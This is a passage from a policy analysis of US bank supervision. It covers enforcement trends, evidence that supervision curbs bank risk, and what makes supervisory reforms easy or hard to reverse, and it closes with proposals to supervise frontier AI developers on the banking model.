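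That is possible, but the level of enforcement looks less unusual than the decline. Dividing the recent averages by GAO's March 2024 bank counts gives roughly six formal actions a year per 100 banks for the Fed, four for the FDIC and ten for the OCC. The Fed's figure is somewhat too high because it includes actions against holding companies and foreign banks. Still, these numbers don't show that the Fed now punishes banks less often than the FDIC.

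Klein and Connell conclude that enforcement works more like a ratchet than a pendulum. It fell during Trump's first term, then levelled off or kept falling under Biden. They admit that the pandemic and the 2023 bank runs make it hard to say whether this pattern is permanent.

### The drop in 2025

Their data include only one year of Trump's second term, which they thought was too little to draw firm conclusions about his new appointees. Two narrower counts fell steeply that year.

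*The Regulatory Paradox* (Klaros, 2026), by a consultancy that advises banks, counts only formal actions over money-laundering controls. It lists 40 in 2024, nine in 2025, and two in the part of 2026 it covers. The Fed has taken none since 2024. *Severe enforcement action terminations reach 6-year high in 2025* (Dela Cruz and Shahbaz, 2026) uses S&P's count of "severe" actions of all kinds, in which new actions fell to a record low in 2025. The agencies also ended 62 existing ones that year, the most since they ended 77 in 2019.

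The new officials had said they would do this. Matthew Bisanz, a law firm partner, sees "a strong shift to focusing on material financial harm" and away from punishing technical failures, according to Mayer Brown's *Severe enforcement action terminations reach 6-year high in 2025* (2026). The drop in 2025 is therefore the best evidence in the public record that party matters. The number of actions ended also fits this pattern, since it was high in 2019 and 2025, both years under Trump. But an agency may end an action because the bank has fixed its problems, and by 2019, a decade after the crisis, many banks had had time to do so.

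The fall in money-laundering cases also looks larger because 2024 was a peak, and new administrations often start slowly. In April 2025, Klaros (2025) noted that regulators had taken very few actions since Trump's return, as in Biden's first months. It warned against comparing either with Clinton or Obama, who both took office when the banking system was unstable. But a slow start cannot fully explain the count of two cases for 2026, which dates from after April, more than a year into the new administration.

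### What the public counts leave out

Klein and Connell recognise that supervisors could have become stricter in private while punishing fewer banks in public. They answer that settling matters in private is itself lenient, as when police catch teenagers with alcohol and let them go with a warning. The comparison is only partly right, because a confidential rating can stop a large bank from buying other companies, which may hurt it more than a modest public fine.

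The Fed's confidential totals have swung back and forth more. Open findings at large firms rose under Barr and had fallen sharply by the end of 2025. Ratings also got worse under Barr, but roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in the Fed's 2026 report, according to American Banker. The new definition helped raise that share.

So party may influence what examiners do in private more than it influences formal enforcement. But the evidence comes from one swing at one agency, and that swing only partly matches the change in party. Ratings at large firms had been getting worse since 2019, when Quarles was still in charge. Barr's supervisors also had a good nonpolitical reason to be stricter in 2023, because three large banks had just failed.

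There have also been too few changes of government, only three between 2015 and 2025, to separate the effect of the party in power from other influences on supervision. Until Trump's second term, agency heads served fixed terms that did not line up with the president's, so an Obama appointee still chaired the FDIC in Trump's second year and Quarles was still at the Fed under Biden.

### Memory of the last crisis

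Barr prefers an explanation based on the boom-and-bust cycle. In his July 2025 speech, soon after Bowman had succeeded him, he argued that governments weaken financial regulation during booms, which makes the following busts worse. People forget the last crisis and begin to see the rules it prompted as a burden. Banks lobby hard for relief, and they have more success once people have forgotten why the rules exist. New products also develop faster than the rules for them, and regulators hesitate to restrict ones that may be useful.

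The law professor John Coffee and the economist Jihad Dagher have described similar patterns. Coffee writes of a "regulatory sine curve", in which oversight tightens after a crash and relaxes as markets recover, and Dagher writes of "regulatory cycles".

Barr described three crises. In the 1920s, banks moved into property lending and the securities business, but capital requirements did not change to match. About 9,000 of the country's 23,000 banks failed in the Depression that followed. In the 1980s, Congress and the states let savings and loan associations (thrifts) make riskier loans, and their regulator relaxed capital requirements and enforced them less. By 1989 fewer than 3,000 thrifts were left, and more than 500 were insolvent. The clean-up cost $160 billion. Before the 2008 crisis, Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from oversight, and the head of one financial regulator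 posed with a chainsaw to show his commitment to cutting rules.

Presidents of both parties signed the laws that loosened the rules before the last two of these crises. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan signed the thrift laws of 1980 and 1982, and Bill Clinton signed the financial laws of 1999 and 2000. This suggests that deregulation did not depend mainly on which party held the White House.

Barr's history has some weaknesses as evidence. He chose three disasters and looked for weakened regulation before each one, but he did not look for booms in which governments loosened the rules and nothing went wrong. He also counts it as weakening when regulators fail to keep up with changes in the market, and it would be hard to find a crisis before which they had kept up. His strongest evidence compares banks within a single crisis. In the Depression, banks in states with stronger rules, such as higher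 capital requirements, were less likely to fail.

The thrift crisis also does not fit very well with the idea that rules loosen because people forget the last crisis. Thrifts were already in trouble from high interest rates, and Congress could see a crisis coming. It loosened the rules further in the hope that thrifts would grow out of their trouble.

The enforcement counts fit Barr's theory better than the idea that supervision swings with the party in power, at least until 2023. Klein and Connell's data start in 2015, seven years after the crisis, and show a decline that continued regardless of who was in charge. But if Barr is right, the bank failures of March 2023 should have refreshed people's memories and led to more enforcement. The OCC's total did jump in 2024, and the FDIC's rose slowly in recent years, but the Fed's average stayed low even though the Fed had supervised Silicon Valley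 Bank (SVB). The 2023 failures may have been too brief to have the same effect as the 2008 crisis. Few depositors lost money, and the economy kept growing.

### Lobbying and careers

Another explanation is that banks influence their supervisors. Thomas Lambert found in 2018 that regulators were about 45% less likely to start an enforcement action against a US bank that lobbied than against one that did not. He used statistical methods to adjust for the many other differences between these banks, but such methods rarely remove every difference. He also found that the lobbying banks were riskier, which makes it harder to argue that they faced fewer actions because they were safer.

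Supervisors may also be thinking about their next job. Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Regulator's Career Option*, treats the chance of a job at a regulated firm as a financial option. In the model, a regulator who joins the firm receives a share α of its value V and gives up a government salary worth K. The option pays αV − K if that is positive and zero otherwise, because the regulator can stay in government if moving would mean a loss. The option is worth more when the firm's value is more volatile, because the regulator gains if the firm does very well and loses nothing if it does badly. A regulator with this in mind would have a reason to tolerate risk. The calibration is only illustrative, and Charles-Cadogan does not claim that regulators in general behave this way.

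Some evidence suggests that regulators value the option of moving to industry. Charles-Cadogan describes a 2025 study by Kalmenovitz and co-authors, who used payroll records for 22 million federal employees. Employees above a certain salary face restrictions on the work they may do after leaving government, and an unusual number earn just below that salary. In agencies with broad powers and frequent contact with industries that pay well, the study estimates that 49% of regulators respond to this incentive and that they give up 7.4% of the wages they could have earned. Regulators who later moved to industry had started fewer enforcement actions. The records cover the whole federal government, so the figures may differ for bank examiners.

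These studies help explain why some banks get gentler treatment than others and why some officials are gentler than their colleagues, but not why the total fell. Lobbying or the attraction of private jobs could explain the fall only if it had grown over the decade, and had grown more at the Fed than at the OCC.

### Do banks that get more attention take less risk?

None of this would matter much if supervision made no difference to banks. Its effect is hard to test because supervisors spend most of their time on banks that are large or in trouble. Simply comparing heavily supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful, just as comparing people who see doctors often with people who don't would make doctors look harmful.

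Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, got around this problem by using the Fed's 12 districts, whose boundaries go back to the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Each Reserve Bank supervises the holding companies based in its district, and its managers pay most attention to the biggest ones. At the end of 2014, the biggest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the biggest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A company with $20 billion would therefore get more attention in St Louis than in New York because of its rank in the district, regardless of its own risks.

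The three economists, who worked at the New York Fed, checked this against confidential records of how examiners spent their time from 2006 to 2014. The top firms in each district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice as many examiner hours as expected for their size, complexity, performance and ratings. The economists then matched these firms with similar ones that did not rank near the top of their own districts.

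The firms that received more attention had shares of bad loans about 15% to 25% lower, and their earnings and share prices were less volatile. The study estimates that 20% more supervisory hours go with a 9% to 10% drop in earnings volatility. That drop reduces the risk of default about as much as raising the capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. For example, a bank with a capital ratio of 10% and the extra supervision would be about as safe as a similar bank with a ratio of 11.5% to 12% without it.

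These firms did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn lower profits. A later analysis by Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) found that the differences in risk appear mainly during recessions. Anyone who judges a lighter approach after a few good years may therefore conclude too early that it has done no harm.

The main doubt about this research is that the largest bank in a region may differ in other ways, such as having more loyal customers or weaker competitors, and so have less need to take risks. The economists tried to adjust for this and got similar results, but they could not rule it out. They also could not tell which of the things examiners did in the extra hours helped. They suggest that supervisors may give a bank's risk managers more influence in arguments with colleagues who want to expand, or may pass on good practices from other banks.

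### Two field agents for almost 500 thrifts

A stronger test comes from an accidental disruption to thrift supervision in 1983. The regional Federal Home Loan Bank in Little Rock supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas. That September it moved to Dallas, mainly for the better airport. It offered its staff little help with moving, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned. Most of those who stayed were clerks and junior assistants, and only two field agents remained to cover almost 500 thrifts. Supervision took about two years to return to normal.

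*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) compares the roughly 170 federally chartered thrifts in this district with those in the rest of the country, which had the same rules but had kept their supervisors. Risky property lending followed similar trends in both groups before the move, then rose quickly in the district without supervisors. By the end of 1985, the loss of supervision had raised the share of these thrifts' assets in such investments by about seven percentage points.

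The thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting devices that the rules allowed. Excluding these devices, their capital fell by about one percentage point of assets, when thrifts on average reported only about 3.5%.

In early 1986 the other districts promised 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign in the district. Many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76% from the previous year, and the thrifts stopped adding to their extra risk.

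Texas was in an oil and property boom at the time, which could have led to the same behaviour. Kandrac and Schlusche got nearly the same result when they left out Texas. They also compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, since neither state depended much on oil, and found that the Arkansas thrifts took more risk. They found no increase in risky lending at similar commercial banks in the same district, which had other supervisors.

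They estimate that the loss of supervisors raised the odds of failure by 30%, causing about 24 extra failures and costing the thrifts' insurance fund about $5.4 billion. This estimate is less certain than the other findings because they inferred the extra failures from how strongly the same risks predicted failure in other districts. Failed thrifts in the district also cost the fund more in proportion to their size, partly because insolvent ones stayed open longer.

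This is good evidence that supervision can restrain risk even when the rules stay the same. But these thrifts lost nearly all their supervision just after Congress had let them into businesses that most of their managers did not know. Nothing so extreme has happened to banks since 2008. Fed examiners who wait for better proof still examine banks, and the banks' managers still expect them to return.

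The case also bears on what supervisors should look at. At the time, thrifts had separate examiners and supervisors. The examiners checked the books for rule breaches and could not judge what a loan was worth. The supervisors judged loans and managers, and asked boards to correct anything they thought unsafe. Most of the people who resigned in 1983 were supervisors. This suggests that judgement is an important part of effective supervision, which Barr and Bowman would both accept. But examinations per thrift also fell, by 28%, so Kandrac and Schlusche could not measure the effect of losing the supervisors alone.

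### The same bank with two supervisors

Supervisors can also differ in how harshly they judge the same bank, even when the government doesn't change. State and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings. The paper's main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*.

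Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did at the same banks, and state examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Because the two alternate at each bank, differences between banks can't explain the gap. Banks also reported more bad assets, more capital and lower profits under federal examiners. Banks seem to have put off reporting some of their losses until federal examiners arrived.

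The leniency probably did harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that it was associated with higher failure rates and lower repayment of government aid by banks. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because a state with lenient examiners may also have had a weak economy. The gap between the two sets of examiners was related to how much weight each gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to their resources. A state official may be reluctant to press a bank to cut its lending during a local slump.

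The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. This conflicts somewhat with the federal payroll evidence, although the two studies covered different people and decisions.

Which agency examines a bank can matter a great deal. Both sets of examiners worked under the same president and used the same rating scale, yet one lowered ratings nearly twice as often as the other. Nobody has shown an effect that large from a change in the party in power.

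### What does strict supervision cost?

Bankers say that strict supervision makes them lend less, and most of the research supports this. Hirtle and colleagues list six studies, published between 1995 and 2014, of what happens when examiners assess risk more strictly. Most found that banks' lending grew more slowly, that banks became choosier about borrowers, or both. But Hirtle and colleagues' own study found no significant slowdown in lending. One possible reason is that examiners tend to become stricter when the economy is getting worse and banks would be lending less anyway, whereas Hirtle and colleagues compared similar banks in different districts at the same time.

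Slower lending does harm only if the missing loans would have been good ones. The thrifts without supervisors lent much more, and many loans of the kind they made later went bad. It is hard to tell from the earlier studies whether slower lending kept loans from sound small businesses or from developers who should never have had them.

Lending can also move outside banks. Kim and others, in a 2018 paper cited by Charles-Cadogan, studied the 2013 guidance on leveraged lending. The guidance affected lending at closely supervised banks, but some of the risk shifted to nonbank lenders. Depositors were probably safer as a result, but whether the financial system was safer depends on how much those lenders had borrowed from banks.

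The evidence on how supervision affects bank profits is mixed. Hirtle and colleagues found no loss of profit at banks that received more attention from supervisors. They also cite a study by Rezende and Wu in which banks that had to be examined more often earned higher profits and lost less on loans. But banks reported lower returns under federal examiners than under state ones. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz found in *Regulatory Burden and Bank Risk* that large banks became more profitable and spent less on compliance after the 2018 Act relieved them of some requirements.

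Chronopoulos and colleagues studied 91 bank holding companies from 2015 to early 2020, so their sample is closer to today's banks than those in the other studies. They found that the banks that got relief under the Act also took more risk. But the Act mainly changed rules, and the Fed was changing its supervision in the same years, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. It also ends just as the pandemic began, when the banks had earned the higher profits but had not yet been through a recession with the extra risk.

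### How far do these results apply to the largest banks?

This research provides the least evidence about the eight largest firms. Hirtle and colleagues had to exclude the very largest banks because there were no similar banks that received less supervisory attention to compare them with. The thrifts of the 1980s were small, and the study of state and federal examiners covered only banks with up to $10 billion in assets.

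The effect may be smaller at the largest banks. Large teams of examiners already supervise them, so a few more hours may add little, and their businesses may be too complex for any team to follow fully. These banks may also have more influence over their supervisors. But the failure of one would do so much damage that even a small reduction in the risk would be very valuable.

The studies also looked at a different kind of change from the reforms of 2025 and 2026. Hirtle and colleagues measured examiners' hours, and Kandrac and Schlusche studied a loss of staff, but most of the recent reforms concern what examiners may order a bank to do after finding a problem. An examiner could spend as long at a bank as before but write an observation instead of a matter requiring attention. The research does not show whether banks behave better mainly because someone is watching and asking questions,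 in which case this change may do little harm, or because they have to obey, in which case it could do a good deal of harm.

The New York Fed study also doesn't estimate the effect of Bowman's staff cuts, because its economists had records only for examiners at the regional Reserve Banks, and the planned cuts are in Washington.

The results apply best to regional banks with tens of billions of dollars in assets, which were large enough to appear in the records of supervision hours and common enough to have a match in another district. SVB was one of these banks until 2021, and before then its scheduled hours fell by more than twice the difference in the New York Fed's example.

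## What makes a change of supervisory approach easy or hard to reverse?

The Fed put its new limits on supervisory findings in a staff memo, which the next Vice Chair for Supervision could withdraw in a day. The OCC and the FDIC put similar limits in a regulation, which the agencies' next leaders would probably need most of a year to replace. A reversal also depends on how soon a new president can replace the officials in charge, and on whether the agencies still have the staff and records to return to the earlier approach.

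### From a speech to a statute

| Form of the change | Example | What a successor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Barr's 2024 call for speed and force | Give a different speech |
| Internal memo | The Fed's operating principles of 2025 and 2026 | Have staff sign a new memo |
| Published guidance | The Fed's 2013 letter abolishing observations | Issue a new letter, and possibly report it to Congress |
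| Manual | The OCC's 2023 policy on persistent weaknesses | Publish a revised manual, which can take effect the same day |
| Rule made after public comment | The OCC and FDIC definition of an unsafe or unsound practice | Propose a new rule, answer the comments, and defend it if someone sues |
| Statute | The 2018 Act | Win votes in both houses of Congress and the president's signature |

On 27 August 2026 the OCC issued two revised manuals along with the joint rule. The manuals took effect that day, but the rule did not take effect until 2 November. According to *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the manuals restrict the "lookbacks" that examiners had often ordered, in which a bank searches years of old files for mistakes. Examiners now need specific grounds and a senior official's approval, and a lookback over reports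 of suspicious activity will generally cover no more than one year. A new comptroller could drop these limits as quickly as the OCC adopted them.

A rule is easy to stop if an agency finishes it late in a president's term. The OCC completed its fair access rule six days before President Biden took office, then paused it before it took effect.

Statutes are the hardest to undo. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so the 2018 Act needed support from both parties, and a repeal would too. But an agency can neglect a statute. The Fed has still not finished the early intervention rule that Congress ordered in 2010.

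### Undoing the memo and undoing the rule

The Fed has already replaced its memo twice, most recently on 24 September, when it updated the Guynn and Williams version of April 2026. The principles thus went through three versions in eleven months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, another law firm's note, points out that the Fed could make such changes immediately because the procedures for regulations do not apply to them.

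When the Fed published the first version, it said it expected to put the principles into public guidance or regulations "where appropriate", according to Sullivan & Cromwell. By early September 2026 it had not announced a rulemaking. Crowell & Moring therefore considers the relief for holding companies the least durable part of the reforms. A stricter vice chair would need a fourth memo and some retraining of examiners to restore the old threshold.

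The OCC and the FDIC took ten months to get from a proposal to a published rule. To reverse the rule, the agencies' future leaders would have to go through the same steps, and it would bind them in the meantime because courts hold agencies to their own regulations. If an FDIC examiner issued an MRA below the rule's threshold during those months, the bank could appeal on the ground that the FDIC had broken its own rule.

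Stricter officials could still get around parts of the rule without repealing it. The agencies' promise to issue matters requiring attention (MRAs) only for substantive violations of banking law is discretionary, so new officials could issue them for minor violations too. Crowell & Moring thinks examiners may cite such violations to address weaknesses they used to call poor risk management. On 1 September the OCC proposed making the restraint binding, but the FDIC did not join the proposal. Examiners also keep their discretion over ratings. But unless the rule changed, they could not order a bank to repair a weak committee without showing either likely harm or a violation of law.

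### How a court would judge a reversal

If successors replaced the rule with a stricter one, banks might well sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can strike down a rule if the agency's reasoning is arbitrary. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court said that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency has to explain more if the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those it relied on before.

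The agencies said in the Federal Register (2026) that their experience did not show weak procedures to be an early warning. Successors would therefore have to explain why the agencies had changed their minds, perhaps with evidence from the confidential files.

Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision, courts must also interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, although Congress can still give an agency discretion. The OCC and the FDIC cite a 1978 appeals court ruling that Congress meant regulators to define unsafe practices as they gained experience. If judges still accept this, later officials could choose a broader definition, especially since the agencies adopted the current one partly "as a matter of policy". If judges instead define the term themselves, their definition will bind officials of both parties.

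Lawsuits restrain strict supervisors more than lenient ones. A bank can challenge a fine or a tougher rule, but few people could show harm from a finding that examiners never wrote. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) repeated the Court's earlier view that the executive branch decides "how aggressively to pursue legal actions" against people who break the law.

### Who can fire the supervisors

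The president nominates and the Senate confirms the leaders of all three agencies, but some are harder to remove than others. The Comptroller of the Currency serves a five-year term within the Treasury, and the president can dismiss the comptroller but must give the Senate reasons. The FDIC has a five-member board that includes the comptroller. The members the president appoints directly serve fixed terms, but the law does not expressly require cause for removing them. Fed governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". One of them also serves a four-year term as Vice Chair for Supervision.

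*Trump v. Slaughter* was about a different agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had let Congress protect FTC members from such dismissals. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officials who use it for him. It counted writing binding rules, deciding cases within the agency and suing companies as uses of executive power.

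The FDIC also writes rules and brings cases against the companies it oversees, so the decision leaves little room to argue that its board members have implied protection from dismissal. The decision matters less at the OCC, whose head the president could already dismiss. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* warns that regulated companies may see "more regular policy shifts", and the National Law Review expects agencies to change more with each election. Fixed terms used to delay such changes, but a president would no longer have to wait for them to run out.

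The U.S. Supreme Court treated the Fed differently in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as *Slaughter*. In August 2025 Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor whose term runs until 2038, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. No president had fired a governor in the Fed's 111 years. The justices voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continues. They held that courts can review a president's reasons for firing a governor, and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which wanting a "more congenial" replacement does not meet. They also held that a governor must hear the evidence and have a chance to answer it before being removed. The justices did not decide whether the allegations would justify removal if true, and Trump may try again with proper notice.

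The majority based the Fed's special status on monetary policy, which it thought politicians should not control. It compared the Fed to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept out of the president's control. Examining banks is a separate job from setting monetary policy. In a footnote, the majority upheld the Fed "with its existing enforcement authorities", but would not say that Congress could add regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, asked whether all the Fed's current powers are connected enough to monetary policy, and whether the Court was simply letting it keep any that are not.

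For now, a president cannot remove a Fed governor for supervising banks too strictly or too leniently. Trump's lawyers accepted that a policy disagreement is not cause for removal. *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and adds that Congress could define "cause" more precisely or abolish the protection.

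The title of vice chair may be less secure than a seat on the board. Barr gave up the title in February 2025, more than a year early, to avoid a dispute over it, and stayed on as a governor. Bowman's four-year term as vice chair runs until June 2029, so a president who takes office that January may have to wait five months to replace her or start a similar dispute.

The Fed's leaders are therefore the hardest to replace, although their reforms are the easiest to undo. A new president could install acting heads at the OCC and the FDIC almost at once, but those heads would then be bound by the rule for most of a year.

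### Executive Order 14215

A president can also try to direct supervisors without firing them. Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), on 18 February 2025. The order exempts the Fed's monetary policy but covers its "supervision and regulation of financial institutions".

Under the order, independent agencies must send significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them. Their chairs must regularly consult the president's advisers about priorities, and each agency must create a White House liaison post. The president's budget office sets performance standards for agency heads and reports to the president on how well they meet those standards. Staff must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. The order also lets the budget office restrict how agencies spend money from Congress,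 but this probably matters little to bank supervisors, who raise their own funds.

White House review adds a step to making a rule but usually not to writing a memo. The executive order requiring that review may therefore encourage agencies to use memos, which are easier to reverse. *Trump v. Cook* does not settle whether the president would have cause to remove a Federal Reserve governor who refused an instruction about supervision. The next president could revoke the order with a signature, but may prefer to keep the power it provides.

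### Staff, closed findings and lost records

The Fed's planned staff cuts would take far longer to reverse than to make. Most of the cuts rely on people choosing to leave, so the Fed has limited control over which skills it loses.

A new examiner usually needs several years of training and supervised work before leading an examination. If a vice chair took over in mid-2029 and began hiring at once, the Fed might not benefit fully from the new staff until 2032 or 2033, around the time of the next change of president. Hiring from banks is quicker, but those recruits also need time to learn the job. The thrift district that lost most of its supervisors in 1983 could borrow staff from other districts. Borrowing staff would be harder if several agencies had shrunk at the same time.

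Findings are easier to close than to reopen. If later Fed leaders thought the Fed's 2026 review had closed some MRAs too early, examiners would have to return to each bank and gather new evidence, and the bank could show them the letter that closed the original finding. The OCC has kept one safeguard, a requirement that its examiners label a repeated problem as a repeat, which makes escalation more likely.

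OCC and FDIC records will also become less detailed, because examiners no longer track how banks respond to their observations. Crowell & Moring advises banks to keep such records themselves, since a future examiner may see the same weakness differently. Banks that follow this advice will relax their controls less than the new rules allow, but a bank that wants to save money can ignore it.

Some effects of lighter supervision outlast the policy. For example, a bank that regains its "well managed" status can buy a competitor, and a later downgrade will not undo the purchase.

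Unwritten changes are also hard to reverse because successors have no text to repeal. The extra caution that Fed examiners learned under Quarles continued under Barr, and the public heard about it only after SVB failed. A speech has no legal force, but it may have a more lasting effect than a memo if it changes what examiners think their superiors want.

This may help explain the ratchet that Klein and Connell found in enforcement. In their Brookings analysis, they reject the pendulum metaphor partly because it implies that supervision swings equally far in both directions.

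### What slows a swing, and how banks can escape one

State supervisors did not adopt the federal reforms. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state-chartered banks of some of the largest US banking groups, has announced no change. A state examiner may write a formal finding about a weakness that a federal examiner records only as an observation, and the Fed considers that finding when it assesses the holding company. The state supervisors' association warned of inconsistent results and asked the OCC and the FDIC to wait for the Fed before completing their rule, but the two agencies went ahead.

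However, states can't be relied on to check federal loosening. National banks have no state supervisor, and Agarwal and colleagues found that state examiners were more lenient than federal examiners with the same banks.

Some federal penalties can also apply to conduct older than a presidential term. The Treasury's money-laundering unit has six years from a transaction to impose a fine, and its sanctions office has ten. The OCC's one-year limit on lookbacks does not bind either of them, so a bank that stops searching its old files may still be fined under the next administration.

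GAO and the inspectors general continue to press for their recommendations when administrations change, but they can't force an agency to carry them out. The Fed's inspector general must investigate a costly bank failure, but the investigation comes too late to prevent the damage.

A bank can escape a stricter supervisor by switching to another. If a new vice chair withdrew the Fed's memo while the FDIC's rule remained in force, a state-chartered bank could leave the Federal Reserve System to benefit from the FDIC's threshold, though its holding company would stay under the Fed. A national bank can switch to a state charter, and the OCC then loses the bank's fees. An agency therefore risks losing banks if it tightens alone and may attract them if it loosens alone.

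### Proposals for steadier supervision

Bankers want to limit examiners' discretion because they worry about unfair findings. Their critics also want to limit it, because they worry that examiners will miss problems. Published standards therefore appeal to both. According to the Federal Register, one supporter of the OCC and FDIC rule thought a written threshold would make the agencies more accountable when banks appeal. Others wanted the agencies to publish a list of prudent practices, or to presume that banks following certain standards were acting prudently. The agencies refused, so examiners still decide what counts as imprudent. One opponent of the rule argued that regulations had failed to keep up with changes in banks' products before the 2008 crisis. A fixed list of prudent practices would also fall behind as products changed.

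The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine welcomed the Fed's reforms but still wants a more effective appeals process. Independent judges would protect banks from weak findings and be harder for a new agency head to influence. But banks will not appeal when examiners miss a problem, so appeals alone would make supervision more lenient. An inspector general could offset this by regularly checking a sample of the findings that managers removed from draft letters.

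Publishing more totals would help outsiders notice when supervision changes. The Fed publishes the number of open findings but could also publish how many it opened, closed and downgraded each year, sorted by subject. Outsiders could then tell a sudden rise in downgrades from a year in which banks fixed their problems. Supervisors could group banks to avoid identifying any of them. However, totals would not show whether the closed findings had been important, and an agency could still change its definitions.

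### Can automatic triggers work?

GAO wants some warning signs to require supervisors to act, whoever is in charge. Prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991, already does this for capital. The table gives the main thresholds for total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets. Banks must also meet several other capital ratios.

| Category | Threshold | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
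| Well capitalized | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | The bank must submit a plan to restore capital and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Supervisors must do more, such as making the bank raise capital or replace managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | The authorities normally take control of the bank within 90 days |

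Under prompt corrective action, Congress fixed the capital categories and their consequences, while the agencies set most of the ratios by regulation. The system has survived every change of government since 1991. A new agency head cannot end it by memo, and the thresholds are public.

But capital often falls too late to give a useful warning, as at SVB and Signature Bank. In 2011 GAO found that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund after the 2008 crisis.

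Supervisors can also help a bank stay above a threshold. In May 2008 a senior official at the agency then supervising thrifts let IndyMac, a California thrift, count $18 million of new capital as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac well capitalized on paper, but the thrift failed in July.

A trigger based on liquidity would also need protection from such adjustments, because when SVB failed its own liquidity stress test, it responded partly by relaxing the test's assumptions. A useful trigger would have to use figures that the bank could not choose, and its consequences would have to take effect even if supervisors saw no emergency.

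The fair-value capital test in the Fed's memo is a possible starting point. Examiners may use it to justify a finding, but they do not have to act when a bank fails it. A rule could require them to act, which would combine the financial measure Bowman favours with the mandatory action GAO wants. SVB would probably have failed the test months before the run.

But rising interest rates reduced the value of bonds at many other banks in 2022. A rule forcing them all to sell would have turned paper losses into real ones and pushed bond prices down further. Stopping dividends and requiring a plan to raise capital would do less damage. Some sound banks would still have to comply, and they would have good reason to lobby the next administration to raise the threshold of harm.

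## Could supervision of AI developers stay stable when governments change?

No federal law lets US officials examine an AI developer the way the Fed examines a bank, so Congress could still design such supervision with the record of bank supervision in mind. Federal policy towards frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, has changed direction twice since 2023, the second time in the middle of an administration.

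### Supervising the company instead of the model

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills borrows from bank supervision the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it. Supervisors could read a developer's internal documents, question its staff and observe its meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a licence. Their legal authority would come from a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

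Wills thinks supervision suits AI because many of the worst risks are still speculative. A government could build expertise without writing detailed rules, and tighten supervision quickly if evidence of danger emerged. Supervisors would also learn about models that a developer uses internally and has not announced.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, builds on this proposal. In 2014 the Fed had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies, and the essay proposes similar teams for AI developers. Developers now do most of their safety testing around the release of a new model. The essay argues that the most serious risks may arise earlier, when a developer uses an unreleased model in its own research, so inspections timed to releases would miss them. As in banking, supervisors would first check how the company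 manages risk, then investigate further if something looked wrong, for example by trying to repeat a test that gave a surprising result.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan borrow banking law's practice of applying rules to firms according to their size. Their sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They count five to ten US companies at the frontier.

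The usual alternative is to regulate models trained with more than a set amount of computation. A California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024 set the threshold at 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the list of companies at the frontier to change more slowly than the methods they use.

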